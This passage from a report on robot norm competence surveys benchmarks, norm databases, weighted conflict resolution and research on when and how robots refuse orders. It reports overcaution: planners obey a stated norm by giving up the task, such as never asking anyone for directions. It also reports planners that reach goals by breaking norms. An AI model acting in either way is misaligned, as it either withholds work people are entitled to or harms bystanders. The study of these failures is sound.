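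One difficulty is that a context can sit inside a larger one. A checkout desk is inside the library, but people there talk at ordinary volume while readers a few metres away whisper. The library's ban on food still applies at the desk. If the norm base has one set of norms for the library and another for the desk, the robot needs a way to combine them. A simple rule is to keep the library's norms at the desk except where the desk has its own norm for the same action. The robot may then talk at ordinary volume at the desk but still can't bring anyone food there. This rule doesn't help when two contexts overlap and neither contains the other, as when a children's story hour spreads into the newspaper corner.

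Place is only part of a context. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz also list the time, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. A robot can find its position on a map, but it has to work out from what it sees and hears whether the story hour has begun, or whether the woman behind the desk is a librarian or a visitor looking for a pen.

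### Recognising a place or reacting to its features

*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, by Malle and colleagues, explores two models of how people activate norms and what each would require of a robot. The 2019 paper by Malle, Bello and Scheutz summarises two such approaches. In the first, the agent collects features until they make a particular context likely enough, then activates that context's whole set of norms. In the second, single features activate norms directly. A chair, somebody else's phone and a person giving a speech each activate their own norms, and the agent never decides what kind of place it is in. It ends up with the right set of norms because the features that activate them usually occur together.

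Psychologists have some evidence that situations activate norms automatically in people. Seeing a library brings to mind the norm of being quiet, which looks like the first model, and seeing garbage on the floor brings to mind the norm against littering, which looks more like the second. Malle, Bello and Scheutz say that nobody yet knows how people do this.

The first model can make serious mistakes when one context is nested inside another. Suppose a robot is in a library with a coffee kiosk in the corner, and initially considers it equally likely that it is in a library or a bookshop. It would see people sitting and reading in 80% of libraries and 20% of bookshops, so once it sees seated readers, the odds are 4 to 1 for a library, a probability of 80%. Then it sees the kiosk's till. Only 5% of libraries have a till, compared with 90% of bookshops. If the two features are independent, the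 odds become 4 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.22 to 1, and the probability of a library drops to 18%. The robot therefore loads the bookshop's norms for the whole room and starts greeting the readers.

A robot built on the second model would cope better with the kiosk, because the till would activate norms about paying and the readers would activate norms about quiet. But many features are ambiguous. A phone on a library table belongs to someone, while one on a table in a phone shop is there for customers to pick up. The robot needs other features to tell the two apart, and with enough of them it is more or less recognising a context after all. It could also miss norms that have no visible trigger, such as a ban on food in a room where nobody is eating.

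Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that the two kinds of guess could support each other. A few norms activated by obvious objects or people would narrow the context. The robot could then use the likely context to work out what else to look for and which further norms to expect, and check those norms against what people do. This depends on norms being specific to one context, so it should work better with prescriptions than with prohibitions, which more often apply in several contexts.

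They also recommend limiting where the robot works. A robot that clears tables in a cafeteria encounters few contexts, and its designers can give it a list of reliable signs for each one. Pepper used a simple version of the first model. It named the kind of room it was in and let the experimenter correct it.

### Indexing norms by situation

Whichever model a designer chooses, the norm base needs an index that links the features a robot detects to the norms that apply. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of about 155,000 norms, each with a description of the situation in which it holds. The descriptions follow the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of social life as a stage performance. They start with a setting, such as a restaurant, and can add conditions on the environment (how crowded it is, the time of day, the country), people's roles, attributes such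 as age, and what else someone is doing. The average norm has 2.6 such conditions.

A customer is encouraged to drink coffee in a café, but a barista working there is not supposed to, and neither is a child in a classroom. Conditions can also combine in ways that a robot couldn't predict if it let each feature activate norms separately. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and it is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working.

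Ziems and colleagues collected norms by giving online workers a setting and a behaviour, then asking for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected from the dentist and from a patient who is still checking in. The workers therefore recorded what makes a norm start or stop applying, which a list of norms for each place leaves out.

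NormBank's three labels are less useful to a planner because they do not separate how common a behaviour is from whether it is required or forbidden. "Unexpected" covers behaviour that is forbidden or taboo as well as behaviour that is just very improbable, and "expected" covers both duties and things people usually do. A robot that avoided everything unexpected would therefore also avoid harmless things that people rarely do.

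The entries also vary in quality. Other workers checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged only about half of it fully correct. Some disagreements between workers came from differences in what they knew. One worker, apparently familiar with a Cambodian tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, and another marked it as unexpected. All the workers lived in the United States. Ziems and colleagues describe the collection as a record of what people expect, and they say nobody should use it for advice on how to behave.

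They also trained language models to predict the label for combinations of setting and behaviour that were not in the training data. The best model was right 75% of the time. Its input was a written description of the situation, which already included details such as whether the person holding the coffee was a barista on shift.

### Do planners notice norms that nobody mentions?

*NormAct*, the benchmark of unspoken norms, tests whether a planner can infer the right norm from a scene by itself. The planners tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three are multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and can write plans for a robot.

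The benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, with 50 variations on each of eleven tasks. Every scene has an ordinary goal that an agent can reach with or without breaking a norm. In one task, the agent has to get to a rubbish bin across a road with a marked crossing. In another, it has to pick up a toy bear from a delivery point where people are in line. It may also have to ask for directions when some of the people nearby are talking to each other, or look for a friend's ball, which is in somebody's bedroom.

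The planner receives a picture from the agent's viewpoint, a copy with the objects numbered, and a list of possible actions. It writes a sequence of actions, the simulator carries them out, and the planner can continue for up to three rounds. The score depends on the actions, so a planner that writes about politeness but then jumps the queue is scored as breaking the norm. The researchers confirmed that each scene has at least one plan that reaches the goal and follows the norm.

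Each planner attempted every scene at each of three levels of help, for 1,650 trials per level. At the first level, the planner received only the goal. At the second, it also received a hint about the category of norm, such as "Please follow traffic rules." At the third, it received the rule itself, in this case to use the crosswalk.

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the norm in 24.7%. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. Hints helped considerably:

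| | Kept the norm | Kept the norm and reached the goal | Failed to identify the norm | Sacrificed goal or norm to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Category hint | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

The last two columns come from a program that assigned a single cause to each failed trial. The category hint is the most informative condition for norm activation because it doesn't include an instruction to use the crosswalk. A planner that improves with the hint must already have had some information about crosswalks but not applied it until the hint indicated that traffic rules mattered.

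Without a hint, compliance was zero on two tasks: mopping a floor, after which the agent should put the mop back, and eating some bread, after which the agent should wash the dish. Both norms require an action after the goal has been reached, when planners tend to stop. The instructions may have made this worse, because every planner received an example in which an agent walks to a table, takes some bread and considers the task complete. But these two tasks don't explain the low overall compliance, since leaving them out raises the average only to about 30%. Planners also went into the private bedroom in almost every trial in which they found the ball.

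### Keeping the norm by giving up the goal

As the hints became more specific, the planners missed fewer norms but made more *goal–norm trade-off errors*, in which they recognized both the goal and the norm but sacrificed one to the other. These errors made up about 44% of all failures when the hint stated the rule, compared with 9% with no hint.

When an agent had to ask for directions, stating the rule against interrupting conversations raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which it both followed the rule and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the stated rule, the agent asked nobody, even though someone nearby was free to talk. A library robot could similarly follow a norm against disturbing readers by never leaving its charging station.

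Compliance figures alone can therefore make an overly cautious planner look good. Scoring rules can also make a task too easy. In one task, the agent wants a toy bear and another person is in the way. Speaking to that person counts as both following the norm and reaching the goal, even if the agent never gets the bear. This probably explains some of the 97% success rate on that task when the rule was stated.

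Stating the rule didn't always help. Compliance on the road-crossing task was 37.3% without a hint and 38.7% when the planners were told to use the crosswalk, so failure to think of the norm can't be the main cause of the violations. The planners may have had trouble finding the crossing in the picture or expressing the route with the available actions.

### What kind of hint helps most?

The researchers then compared six conditions using only Gemini 3 Pro:

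| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant scene facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint generated by another model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

In the retrieval condition, a program searched NormBank using the task, the visible objects and the location, and gave the planner the five best matches. This raised compliance by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A description of the relevant facts raised compliance by 45.5 points, although the description was supposed to contain no norm. For the road, it included the fact that a marked crossing was visible between the agent and its destination.

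This suggests that the planner's main problem was failing to connect the scene to a norm it already knew. But the descriptions gave it more help than the bare facts would have. The description for the bedroom task included an instruction to consider whether to enter, which comes close to stating the norm. Even the purely factual descriptions relied on a person who knew the norm to pick out the relevant facts, which is much of what activating a norm involves.

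The poor result for retrieval is also hard to interpret, because the researchers didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant. NormBank may not contain the right norm for some tasks, which would be a storage problem. If it does contain the norm, the search may have missed it or the planner may have received it and ignored it, and either would be a failure of activation. When the researchers gave Gemini the one correct rule, it complied in 70.4% of trials, so receiving the right norm made a large difference. An audit of the retrieved norms would show how often the search had supplied a relevant one.

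The generated hints came from NormPredictor, a small multimodal model that the researchers trained on other simulated scenes to name the relevant evidence and a likely norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When NormPredictor received the goal without the picture, Gemini's compliance dropped from 50.2% to 36.7%, and Gemini both complied and reached the goal in only 15.8% of trials. Hints generated this way seem to have made the planner cautious about the wrong things. The result with pictures is still promising for robot builders because it shows that a separate norm-detecting program can help a planner without retraining it. However, NormPredictor did much worse on some tasks than others. With its hints, Gemini succeeded in 94% of the toy bear scenes but 16% of the bedroom scenes.

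*NormAct* has other limits. The scenes are synthetic and short, and the researchers decided which norm applied in each, though people might disagree about, for example, whether to wash a plate right after eating a slice of bread. The 550 scenes also come from only eleven templates, so one badly worded hint could affect 50 scenes. The makers of the three planners have since released newer models. Li and colleagues tested two of these, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in NormGym, but they measured how well models learn invented norms, so the results don't show whether the newer models would detect a familiar norm in a picture.

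### Seeing the scene and judging it

A planner that enters the bedroom may have failed to detect the bed, or it may have detected the bed and inferred nothing from it. In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these kinds of failure. They wrote 1,853 questions about what the person filming should do next in 1,077 short first-person videos of everyday life. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the person filming should help but also avoid getting stuck. A model has to choose the best of five actions and the best reason for it.

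The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. The researchers examined the models' written reasoning on 100 of the questions and attributed less than a quarter of the errors to perception and more than 70% to reasoning about norms. In most of the reasoning errors, the model misjudged which actions were sensible. In others, it recognised the relevant norms but gave priority to the wrong one. Errors of this second kind made up a larger share of the better models' errors. Similarly, among *NormAct*'s planners, trade-offs became more common as missed norms became rarer.

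These models are now old. The test also differs from a robot's situation because its prompts call for the most appropriate action, which already directs the models to consider norms. Scores might have been lower if the models had only been given a task.

Retrieval worked better here than in *NormAct*. GPT-4o scored 39.8% with no examples, 41.3% with five random examples from the benchmark, and 49.2% with the five most similar to the scene. The improvement over random examples suggests that similarity matters. The examples were also complete cases with answers, in the same format as the test, whereas *NormAct* supplied short general norms from a different source. A robot might therefore gain more from a record of corrected episodes in its own building than from a large collection of general rules.

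Rezaei and colleagues also tested retrieval on 11 questions about video from a robot's viewpoint. GPT-4o answered five correctly with retrieved examples and one or two without them (the paper reports both figures). People answered eight correctly. Eleven questions are too few to show much, and the model chose among written options rather than controlling a robot.

Models may also reason differently about a scene depending on whether it is given as text or as images. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) compared five multimodal models' answers with people's on questions about the norms in 30 written stories and 30 stories told in images. The models did better on the written stories, and all of them had difficulty with complex norms. The better performance on written stories fits the result that Gemini complied more often once it had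 a written description of the scene.

In EgoNormia, however, the best models given video did better than the best model given written descriptions, which scored 41.5%. Another model had written those descriptions without knowing which details would matter, whereas in *NormAct* a person had chosen the details. So converting a scene into words seems to help mainly when the words include the facts on which the norm depends, and a robot that generates its own descriptions may leave those facts out.

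### Better planning without better noticing

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested planning without vision. They gave 23 language models written tasks that included the relevant facts but didn't say which actions were dangerous. Some dangers were physical, such as leaving a knife where a child could reach it, and others were normative, such as violating someone's privacy. In one task, a delivery robot reaches a church during a session and should wait, but a model's plan has it interrupt. A program checked each plan against conditions that the models couldn't see.

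On a difficult set of 1,044 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but 28.7% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall result, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous. The models received the facts as text, so errors in visual perception can't explain the failures.

Zhang and colleagues separated the ability to plan from the tendency to avoid danger, which they scored even when a plan didn't work. The share of tasks that a model completed safely was close to the product of the two:

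safe completion ≈ workable plans × danger avoidance

For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters produced workable plans for 52.5% of tasks and avoided danger in 52.0%. Under the formula, it would do both in about 27%. A related model with 3 billion parameters produced workable plans for only 0.5% of tasks but avoided danger in 41.4%. The larger model would complete many more tasks safely, mostly because it planned better. Across 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of tasks with workable plans by about 27 percentage points, but raised the share in which the model avoided danger by only 4.5. Three proprietary models that reason at length before answering avoided danger more often, in 71% to 81% of tasks.

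The researchers also ran seven models on the full benchmark of 12,279 tasks. Normative dangers made up 15.7% of the tasks in which all seven models avoided the danger, but 42.5% of those in which none did. The normative tasks had shorter reference plans, averaging 4.3 actions compared with 5.2 for physical dangers, so more complicated plans don't explain the difference. The models had more trouble recognising that a church session or a private document should affect the plan than they had writing the plan.

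Models also avoided danger less often as the safe plan grew longer relative to the dangerous one, and when the researchers added irrelevant actions to the robot's list of possible actions. A robot working in a real building has a long list of possible actions, most of them irrelevant at any moment. Zhang and colleagues' category of normative dangers is broader than the norms in this report because it includes privacy violations and other psychological or social harms.

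A robot that works in one library has an advantage over the planners in these tests, because its norm set may be small enough to check in full. If the set has 40 norms, a program could compare each one with the scene and the proposed plan before the robot moves, instead of picking five from 155,000. *NormAct* didn't test this. The closest condition was the category hint, which raised the share of trials that met both goal and norm from 20.3% to 34.5%. A full check might miss fewer norms, but it could also make trade-off errors more common, so a builder would have to measure how often the robot still delivered the book.

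## What should a robot do when norms conflict, or when someone orders it to break one?

A hospital robot has to serve patients lunch in room order, but a doctor is examining the patient in the first room. One norm forbids interrupting an examination, and another requires serving lunch on time. If the robot waits for the doctor to finish, twenty patients get their lunch late. This is a norm conflict as *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* defines it, because both norms apply and the robot can't follow both.

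The library robot whose shortest route crossed a quiet reading room had a different problem. A norm stood in the way of its task, but no norm required it to take the shortest route. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues call this an action-norm conflict. The robot can always resolve it by giving up some speed or, at worst, the delivery, although the trade-off errors in *NormAct* show that planners often handle even this badly. The lunch robot breaks a norm whatever it does. (The distinction blurs if a designer treats efficiency as a norm too, as Malle and colleagues propose.)

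According to *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms*, planners that treat every norm as a hard constraint fail when they can't resolve a conflict between norms. Standard logics of obligation have a worse problem, known as normative explosion, in which two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory, including harmful actions.

### Priorities, weights and prices

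One solution is to rank the norms. Suppose the ban on interrupting examinations ranks above serving lunch on time. Under strict priority, the robot waits for the examination to end, even though this makes twenty lunches late.

Another approach is to give each norm a weight and choose the plan whose violations have the lowest total weight. If an interruption weighs 10 and each late lunch weighs 1, the robot would interrupt to prevent 20 late lunches, since 10 is less than 20, but it would wait if only nine lunches would be late.

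If breaking a norm only carries a penalty, like the one for crossing the reading room, the robot will break the norm whenever the gain in the task outweighs the penalty. If an interruption loses the robot 10 points and each minute saved earns 1, it will interrupt the doctor to save eleven minutes, even if waiting would not make anyone's lunch late. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues include this kind of deliberate violation in their framework. The penalty, which they call a sanction, can also restrict what the robot may do afterwards, much as a driver can lose a licence as well as pay a fine.

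Strict priority needs the least information, since someone only has to say which norm comes first. But if the norm against interrupting comes first, the robot can't interrupt once even to prevent a thousand late lunches, which few nurses would accept. Weights avoid this by assuming that breaches add up, that the twentieth late lunch is as bad as the first, and that some number of them, say ten, is as bad as one interruption. Malle's ratings of words like "forbidden" don't provide such ratios. Treating a breach as a penalty to be weighed against the task also requires comparing how bad it is to break a norm with how good it is to succeed at the task.

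In most of these systems, the designer sets the numbers. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use fixed priorities but concede that the right ones may depend on context and culture. A ward for people with diabetes, for example, might rank punctual meals above uninterrupted examinations. The researchers planned experiments to find out what people think the priorities should be.

### Broken glass and a phone call

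Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining the two methods by ranking norms first and using weights only among norms of equal rank. The planner they tested uses weights alone. At each time step, it decides for every norm whether to keep it or suspend it, and suspending a norm costs its weight. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total

V = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₜ

where wᵢ is the weight of norm i, and xᵢₜ is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it. As before, γ discounts later steps, here with a value of 0.99. Without this discount, a norm that the robot broke forever would have an infinite cost, and the planner couldn't compare two such plans.

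They tried this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with one person. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking to people while they are speaking 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not injuring people or allowing them to be injured 40,000. With only the cleaning norm, the robot works for as long as its battery allows and then recharges. It suspends the norm for a while so that it won't have to give it up for good. The other three scenarios involve conflicts:

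| Situation | Cost of the alternatives | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Waiting 2.97, vacuuming 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn anyone | Leaving it for one step at least 5,001, vacuuming 200 | Vacuums and damages itself |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warning and leaving the glass 103.96, vacuuming 200 | Interrupts the call |

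The figure of 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 times the 0.125 chance that the person walks into the room. In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8. The interruption therefore adds 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96, to the total. The other 100 is 1/(1 − 0.99), for leaving the glass on the floor forever.

The weights already allow the robot to interrupt a call to prevent an injury, so nobody had to write an exception for that case. The choice also doesn't depend much on the exact weight of the phone norm. Warning has the lowest total penalty of the three options until the weight of an interruption exceeds about 126.

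But the choice does depend on the discount factor. If γ were 0.995, leaving the glass forever would carry a total penalty of 200, the warning and the glass together would carry about 204, and the robot would vacuum. The discount factor makes the mathematics work, but it also determines whether broken glass stays on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

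The weights also imply some uncomfortable trade-offs. One time step of damage to the robot counts as much as a 0.5% chance of injuring someone, since 40,000 × 0.005 = 200. A hospital might want to put preventing injury strictly first. But a heavy machine among people always has some small chance of hurting one of them, so a robot that minimised this chance before considering anything else might never move.

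The tests only demonstrate the planner in a very small world. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and nobody else judged the robot's decisions. The planner also has to know the probability of every outcome, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

A robot could instead infer the weights by watching how someone acts when norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, start with a list of possible norms and search for the weights that best explain a demonstrator's choices. For any set of weights, they build a model that favours actions with a low expected violation cost. In each state, they compare this model with the demonstrator using relative entropy:

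D = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

P(a) is the probability of action a in the demonstrator's observed behaviour, and Q(a) is its probability under the model. If the demonstrator always turns left in a given state and the model gives left a probability of 0.5, D is 0.69. If the model gives left a probability of 0.9, D is 0.11, and if the two probabilities match exactly, D is 0. The program adjusts the weights to minimise the expected discounted total of D over the states the demonstrator passes through.

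The test used a three-by-three grid. The demonstrator, a program running the researchers' planner, started in the bottom-left corner. One norm required it to be in the top-left cell, and another prohibited it from being in the cell in between. The list of possible norms also included the opposite of each, as a distraction. The learner received ten runs of ten steps for each set of weights.

| What the demonstrator did | Real weights (reach good cell, avoid bad cell) | Learned weights |
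|---|---|---|
| Went straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Went round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.32, 0.67 |
| Went round by the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.08, 0.90 |
| Gave up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.93 |

In the first three cases, the learner's policy matched the demonstrator's exactly. In the fourth, the learner gave a small weight to a false norm against entering the good cell and acted wrongly in some states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that one of their settings caused this.

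The first row shows that agents can weigh norms differently and still behave the same way. The demonstrator gave both norms equal weight, while the learner inferred that avoiding the bad cell mattered half as much as reaching the good one. Both go straight through the bad cell, as would any agent that gives avoiding it less than about 1.8 times the weight of reaching the good one. In a building with a shorter detour, the demonstrator might go round while the learner still went through. More varied demonstrations would narrow the range of weights that fit the behaviour.

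Kasenberg and Scheutz also suggest that a robot could invent dilemmas and put them to people. On the ward, it could ask nurses how many late lunches they would accept to avoid one interruption. The researchers call their method impractical for real systems because it is as slow as the planner it builds on. They also doubt its assumption that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts, since knocking a patient over is serious even though it takes only a moment.

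### When should a robot refuse an order?

People usually expect a robot to do what they tell it, so an order to break a norm also creates a conflict. Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, gives the example of a preschooler who orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. Some bad orders are mistakes, as when a forgetful owner tells a care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washing machine.

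*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes five conditions for accepting an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey the person giving the order, and the action must not break a norm. The robot has to check its plan as well as the order, because an order can meet all five conditions while the plan for carrying it out breaks a norm. For example, if a contractor asks for one more floor plank, the robot might plan to tear one off the neighbour's fence. It should then look for another plank instead of refusing the order.

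A robot can also explain why it is refusing an order, which gives the person a chance to address the reason. In one demonstration, the robot Nao stood on a desk and would sit and stand on command. When a person told it to walk forward, it detected the edge and said it couldn't, because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. Because Nao believed the promise, it no longer had a reason to refuse, and it walked forward.

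People sometimes give way to a robot's objections. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues summarise, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just finished building. It protested about the red tower, first in words and later with signs of distress, and complied only after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested how people respond to an objection, not whether a robot can tell when to object. Some participants may also have felt sorry for the robot.

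### Which reason should the robot give?

Sometimes an order violates a norm and is also beyond the robot's abilities. If the robot refuses by saying only that its arms are too weak, people may think it would otherwise be willing. If it mentions only the norm, they may think it is more capable than it is.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested which refusals people prefer from a robot, using data from 97 Americans recruited online. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The three actions are increasingly difficult for the robot, and the three contents are increasingly harmful. Combining them gives nine requests. Each participant saw three of these, watched four possible refusals of each, and picked the best.

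Out of 291 choices, participants chose the refusal that gave only the moral reason 132 times and the one that gave both reasons 126 times. They chose the refusal that mentioned only the robot's abilities 13 times and a plain "I cannot do that" 20 times. Neither the harm nor the difficulty made a noticeable difference. Some participants thought that mentioning the robot's abilities weakened the moral point, while others thought it would discourage people from asking again.

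A robot should therefore state the norm when it refuses a request like these. It is less clear whether the robot should also mention its limitations, partly because the researchers had already told participants what it could and couldn't do. People who didn't know might value the information more. The study also provides little evidence about minor breaches, since participants rated even the empty-cup requests 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness.

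### How strongly should it object?

Briggs and colleagues report an experiment with 58 online participants who watched the robot Pepper teach two people a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper replied with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

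Participants found Pepper's rebuke much too harsh a reply to the request for a hint, and its question slightly too mild a reply to the request involving the wallet. Pepper became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. A robot that isn't sure how serious a violation it is being asked to commit would therefore lose less goodwill by replying mildly.

How much people like a robot's response is a poor guide to whether the response is right, though. In a follow-up with 118 participants, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly but liked a female-presenting one less after it did the same, so a designer who tuned the robot to please them would build their prejudice into it.

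Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, compared more styles of refusal. They repeated an earlier experiment with 31 engineering students, this time with 200 people online. In short videos, a worker called Riley waits until a colleague has left the room and then asks their robot to tamper with a pay code, help cheat on the task, join in bullying the colleague or play a prank. The robot replies in one of four styles. Each participant saw every request once and every style once, and rated the replies from 1 to 7:

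| Style of reply | Effective | Appropriate | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.83 |
| Direct, formal and polite | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.25 |
| Indirect, friendly and informal | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.18 |
| Very indirect, only hinting at disapproval | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.13 |

The two direct styles did better on both effectiveness and appropriateness. One participant complained that some replies didn't contain a yes or a no.

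Mott and colleagues conclude that a robot should refuse worse requests more harshly but always speak directly, a policy they call bounded proportionality. Their data support directness better than varying the harshness. If people wanted the style to match the offence, the best-rated style should have changed from the prank to the pay code. The analysis found evidence against this change in the ratings of effectiveness and proportionality, and was inconclusive for appropriateness. Refusing all of these requests formally and politely would fit the results about as well.

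That doesn't contradict the Pepper experiment, because even the bluntest reply here scored below the middle of the harshness scale. A sharper rebuke might have seemed out of place after the prank.

Participants also had worries that changing the robot's wording could not resolve. Some asked who would see its recordings, whether it would report Riley to a supervisor, and what authority it had over the people it worked with. A robot must be able to detect misconduct to object to it, so it can also be used for surveillance.

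### Emergencies and exceptions

Many norms have exceptions that everyone understands. A hospital robot that normally waits for people to pass should not hold up a team running to a patient whose heart has stopped.

Designers can write such an exception as a separate norm with a higher priority. In a traffic simulation by Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, a hospital emergency activates a norm that permits the car to drive fast everywhere and ignore a stop sign. This norm outranks the speed limit and the stop sign, but the rules about direction remain in force. People can read the exception and argue about it beforehand, but somebody has to foresee the emergency, and the robot has to recognise it. A planner that uses weights can find exceptions that nobody wrote down, as the vacuum cleaner did with the phone call, but it can also find unwanted ones.

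Allowing exceptions also gives people a way to manipulate the robot. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* includes deliberate deception among the reasons robots shouldn't always obey. Someone who wants a robot to open a medicine cabinet could falsely claim that a patient is dying. It would be easy to fool the robot that believed a promise to catch it.

A robot that breaks a norm for a good reason should be able to explain why. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and Phillips (2023) on robots in moral dilemmas. Robots that justified their choice with a norm kept more trust and received less blame than robots that gave a correct causal explanation. On the ward, "I interrupted because the patient next door had fallen" would probably work better than a description of what the sensors detected.

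### When should it ask first?

If a robot isn't sure whether an exception applies, it can ask. Suppose a nurse tells it to enter an isolation room that is normally closed to robots, and it is 70% confident that she has the authority to allow this. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 40 points for entering wrongly, 20 for refusing wrongly, and 2 for taking the nurse's time with a question that settles the matter. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 40 = 12 for entering and 0.7 × 20 = 14 for refusing. Both are higher than the 2 points for asking, so the robot should ask. At 97% confidence, the expected penalty for entering is only 1.2, so the robot should enter without asking. If a patient has collapsed inside and the delay raises the penalty for asking to 30, the robot should enter even at 70% confidence.

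Briggs and colleagues likewise recommend that a robot ask for clarification or soften its objection when it is unsure what it saw, how serious the breach is or what the person intended. But they warn that asking for clarification about a clearly improper request, instead of refusing it, can badly influence the person and bystanders. The effect probably depends on what the robot asks. Pepper would sound willing to help if it asked which pocket the wallet was in. It could instead ask whether the owner had agreed, which is the one fact that could make the request acceptable. It would do better still to ask the owner when she came back, since the person who wants the money has a reason to lie.

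## What goes wrong when a description of human conduct becomes a rule for a robot?

A norm base can match a community's norms exactly and still lead a robot to do wrong. For example, a robot that refuses to take money from a wallet does so because its norm base prohibits theft. If everyone who taught it had thought it acceptable to take visitors' cash, the same learning method would have produced a robot that hands the money over.

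Translating a good norm into a rule for a machine can also distort it. "Be quiet" is clear enough for a human reader, but a planner needs a sound level, a speed or a list of banned actions. Even a well-translated norm may not suit a robot, because robots don't get hungry or embarrassed and can film everyone they pass.

### From "is" to "ought"

A designer might reason that because readers in a library keep quiet and demand quiet of each other, the library's robot ought to keep quiet too. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call this step from a description of people to a rule for a robot the naturalistic fallacy. They adopt a modest version of the idea from the philosopher Daniel Singer, who holds that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Their example is "Few people are honest,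 therefore dishonesty is ethical." Nothing in the premise is about right or wrong, so it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical.

Malle's definition of a norm requires people to demand the conduct as well as engage in it. But their demand is another fact about people, so adding it to the description still doesn't establish what a robot should do.

The designer can make the argument valid by adding the premise that robots ought to do whatever the community does and demands. Kim and colleagues reject this premise. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. If the robot learns only from good conduct, the designer's own ethical standard decides what it learns, and that standard needs a defence. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls systems that imitate people "mimetic" and systems that rest on ethical principles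 "anchored".

A designer's standard can easily go unnoticed when a robot learns from people. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. Kim and colleagues point out that the same method, used on a crowded New York street where people jostle, could have produced a "demon wheelchair". The wheelchair behaved well because somebody had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to learn from.

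Picking good teachers for a robot is hard. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite research on unconscious prejudice and on favouritism towards one's own group, which affect even people who sincerely reject them. Using professional ethicists wouldn't solve the problem, because studies have found that bias and irrelevant details affect their judgments about cases as much as anyone else's.

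A builder could answer that these problems don't matter, because the aim is only to make a robot that people will tolerate. The rule "If you want readers to tolerate the robot, keep it quiet" depends on that goal, not on a moral premise. This seems a fair defence of the Japanese delivery robot that keeps left. The defence fails when conduct that pleases one group wrongs another, because the wronged group has no reason to care that the other is satisfied.

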